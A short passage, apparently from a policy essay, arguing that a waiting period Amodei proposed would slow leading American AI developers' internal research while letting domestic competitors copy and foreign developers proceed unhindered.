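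So far, leading American developers have been much freer to use their best AI for research than to sell it. The government has shown that it can shut off sales within hours, but it has not tried to slow the research loop. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would slow it. If every American developer had to wait equally long, the leader would stay just as many months ahead, but its American competitors could use the wait to copy what it had already done, and foreign developers would not have to wait.
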